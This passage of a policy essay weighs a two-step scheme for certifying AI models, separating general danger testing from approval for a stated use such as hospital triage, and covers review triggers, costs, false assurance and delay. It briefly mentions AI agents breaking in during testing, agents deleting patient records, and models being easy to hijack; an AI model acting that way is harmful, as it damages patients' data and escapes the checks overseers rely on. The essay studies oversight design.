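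| What the certificate states | This version may help the public write and edit text, with its filters on and no ability to send messages | This version, with this software, may rank adult emergency patients if a nurse confirms each ranking | On this date, these weights stayed below the dangerous level in biology and cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning on a stated budget |
| Who holds it | The developer | The hospital | The developer |
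| What ends it | New weights or tools that have not passed a review, or filters that stop working | A new version or type of patient, nurses who stop checking, or too many errors | A better way of fine-tuning the model that brings out a dangerous ability |

The writing assistant doesn't need a second approval, because a clumsy paragraph does little harm. If the certifier withdrew its approval, the developer could switch off the assistant for everyone. Something similar happened in June 2026. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the American government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days that month.

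The hospital would hold its own approval, much as an airline does, because it decides whether nurses have time to check the rankings. With the figures from the earlier example, the tool would exceed the 0.5% limit if nurses skipped the check for one patient in ten. The tool's maker might still need to get it approved as a medical device.

The hospital would also need enough test cases. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) requires at least 73 cases without an error under its stricter rule. A tool that is right only 95% of the time would have about a 2% chance of passing, so 73 correct cases are good evidence of accuracy above 95%. Equally strong evidence that the tool fails in fewer than 0.5% of cases would require about 740 cases without an error.

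A single pass mark would not be enough for the second step. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of its simulations, rejects it below 80%, and refers it to a person in between. An agent that passed 96% could still delete patients' records in the other 4%. The scheme's enforcement is better, because it blocks rejected agents in the underlying platform, where the application's own code cannot bypass the decision. But the block does not apply during development, and several of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 began in tests.

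Publishing a model's weights can make some conditions of use easier to meet. A hospital that runs the weights on its own computers can keep the approved version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a hosted model might change or retire it.

Ending the certificate for the download would not remove any copies, so the certifier should require a wide safety margin before publication.

### What should trigger a new review?

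OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, is a current example of rules for updating an assessment. It covers severe risks, including a model's contribution to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion.

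For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's conclusion. It gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a new use or connection to OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice.

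The exemption for a model with a successor on the way is risky if people keep using the older model, because a report on the new one might not cover the old one. The exemption for unchanged abilities works only if OpenAI keeps checking them, since better tools can bring out more ability from the same weights. The lighter tests that OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed could reveal some of these problems.

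OpenAI's examples do not include a transfer to another operator, though its Preparedness Framework does call for a new decision if the company publishes the weights. A private transfer can matter too. For instance, Anthropic cannot see how people use Claude Gov, because the Pentagon and outside partners run it.

A two-step system could treat each kind of change differently.

| Change | General test | Approval for a stated use |
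|---|---|---|
| New weights | Rerun the automated tests, and the full test if the results pass a fixed limit | Rerun the tests for that use |
| New tools | Repeat the test with the tools connected | Repeat the tests if the approved system can use the tools |
| New purpose | Usually keep the existing result | Require a new approval |
| Transfer to another operator | Repeat the test if the release depended on safeguards that the new operator will control | Require the new operator to apply |

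If the hospital started using its triage tool for children, it would need a new approval, but nobody would have to check again whether the model could help make a weapon. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons also require another review when a weapon's mission or surroundings change substantially. A serious incident should reopen both the general testing and the approval for use, unless investigators can quickly trace it to one of them.

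### Proposals for each step

*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, comes close to the two-step design. It suggests that standards could develop into a modular system. All evaluations would share a common baseline, and evaluators would add modules for particular industries or for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Each organisation in the chain would be responsible for its own part.

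NTIA compares this to finance, where a company can rely on an audited report from the firm that processes its payroll. A hospital could likewise rely on the developer's general test and focus its own testing on its patients, software and staff. The proposal therefore helps most with the second step. NTIA presents it only as one possible outcome and expects the methods to take time to mature.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), contributes more to the first step. It examines how California should carry out SB 53, its law on frontier AI. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must publish a report, including the intended uses, whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Singer and colleagues describe an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government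 checks their claims. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports would also help the second step, because a hospital's regulator could learn from failures elsewhere.

The weakest part of SB 53 may be how compliance is checked. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on news reports, whistle-blowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the government can investigate a false claim under SB 53, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone will notice it.

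The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (September 2026) warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. This is a problem for both general testing and approval for a stated use, since each depends on good tests.

Third Way would replace America's voluntary framework with a compulsory first step and forbid the release of any model that failed it. For the second step, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon test models for its own missions, and again after buying them. A combined system could adopt both ideas.

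### Cost, false assurance and delay

Combining general testing with approval for a stated use would cost more than the United States now spends. Third Way puts the American institute's budget at $15 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded version that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

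Difficult tests are also expensive to write. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

A shared general test can save money. If a general test cost $2 million and each test of a particular use cost $100,000, approving 50 uses would cost $7 million. Repeating the general test for each use would raise the total to $105 million. Testers could also reserve the most expensive testing for models that did well on cheap automated tests.

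A harder problem is that a dangerous model could pass the general test and give false assurance. Testers can miss an ability that a model already has, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safety arguments often also depend on testers seeing early signs of a dangerous ability before it fully develops. Approval for a stated use would not help, because a hospital testing a triage tool would not look for hacking skills. Safety margins and expiry dates would reduce this danger but not remove it.

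Buyers could also mistake a general pass for approval of their own use. The certifier could make this less likely by stating what the test left out and by requiring a separate approval for sensitive uses.

Companies worry about delay too. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Carvao suggests that Congress set time limits for reviews and define a narrow class of models that need them. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), delay can deprive people of useful models, and companies have sometimes released models late, or not at all, in the European Union and Britain.

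The two-step design would avoid some delay because a developer could release a writing assistant while hospitals were still testing the model for triage. Most general tests could also meet Krishna's timetable if they took about as long as the British institute planned. A government without a regular process can also cause disruption, as the 18-day shutdown in June 2026 showed.

### Would large firms benefit?

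Large companies can more easily afford testers and lawyers, so compulsory approval could protect them from competition. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that regulation should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". OpenAI has a stake in such rules, but the concern is reasonable.

California exempts smaller companies from some duties. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and ZwillGen says "large" means annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms some paperwork, but a company with revenue of $400 million could train a model as dangerous as a larger company's.

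Thresholds based on computing power can also miss risky models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although in American government tests they had been much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A regulator could instead give every new general-purpose model a short automated test and require the full test only for models that score high. The government could pay for a small developer's full test. Many small firms would never need to pay for one, because they build products on other companies' models. A start-up that made a triage tool from an approved model would need evidence about patients and nurses, but it could rely on the developer's general test for the rest.
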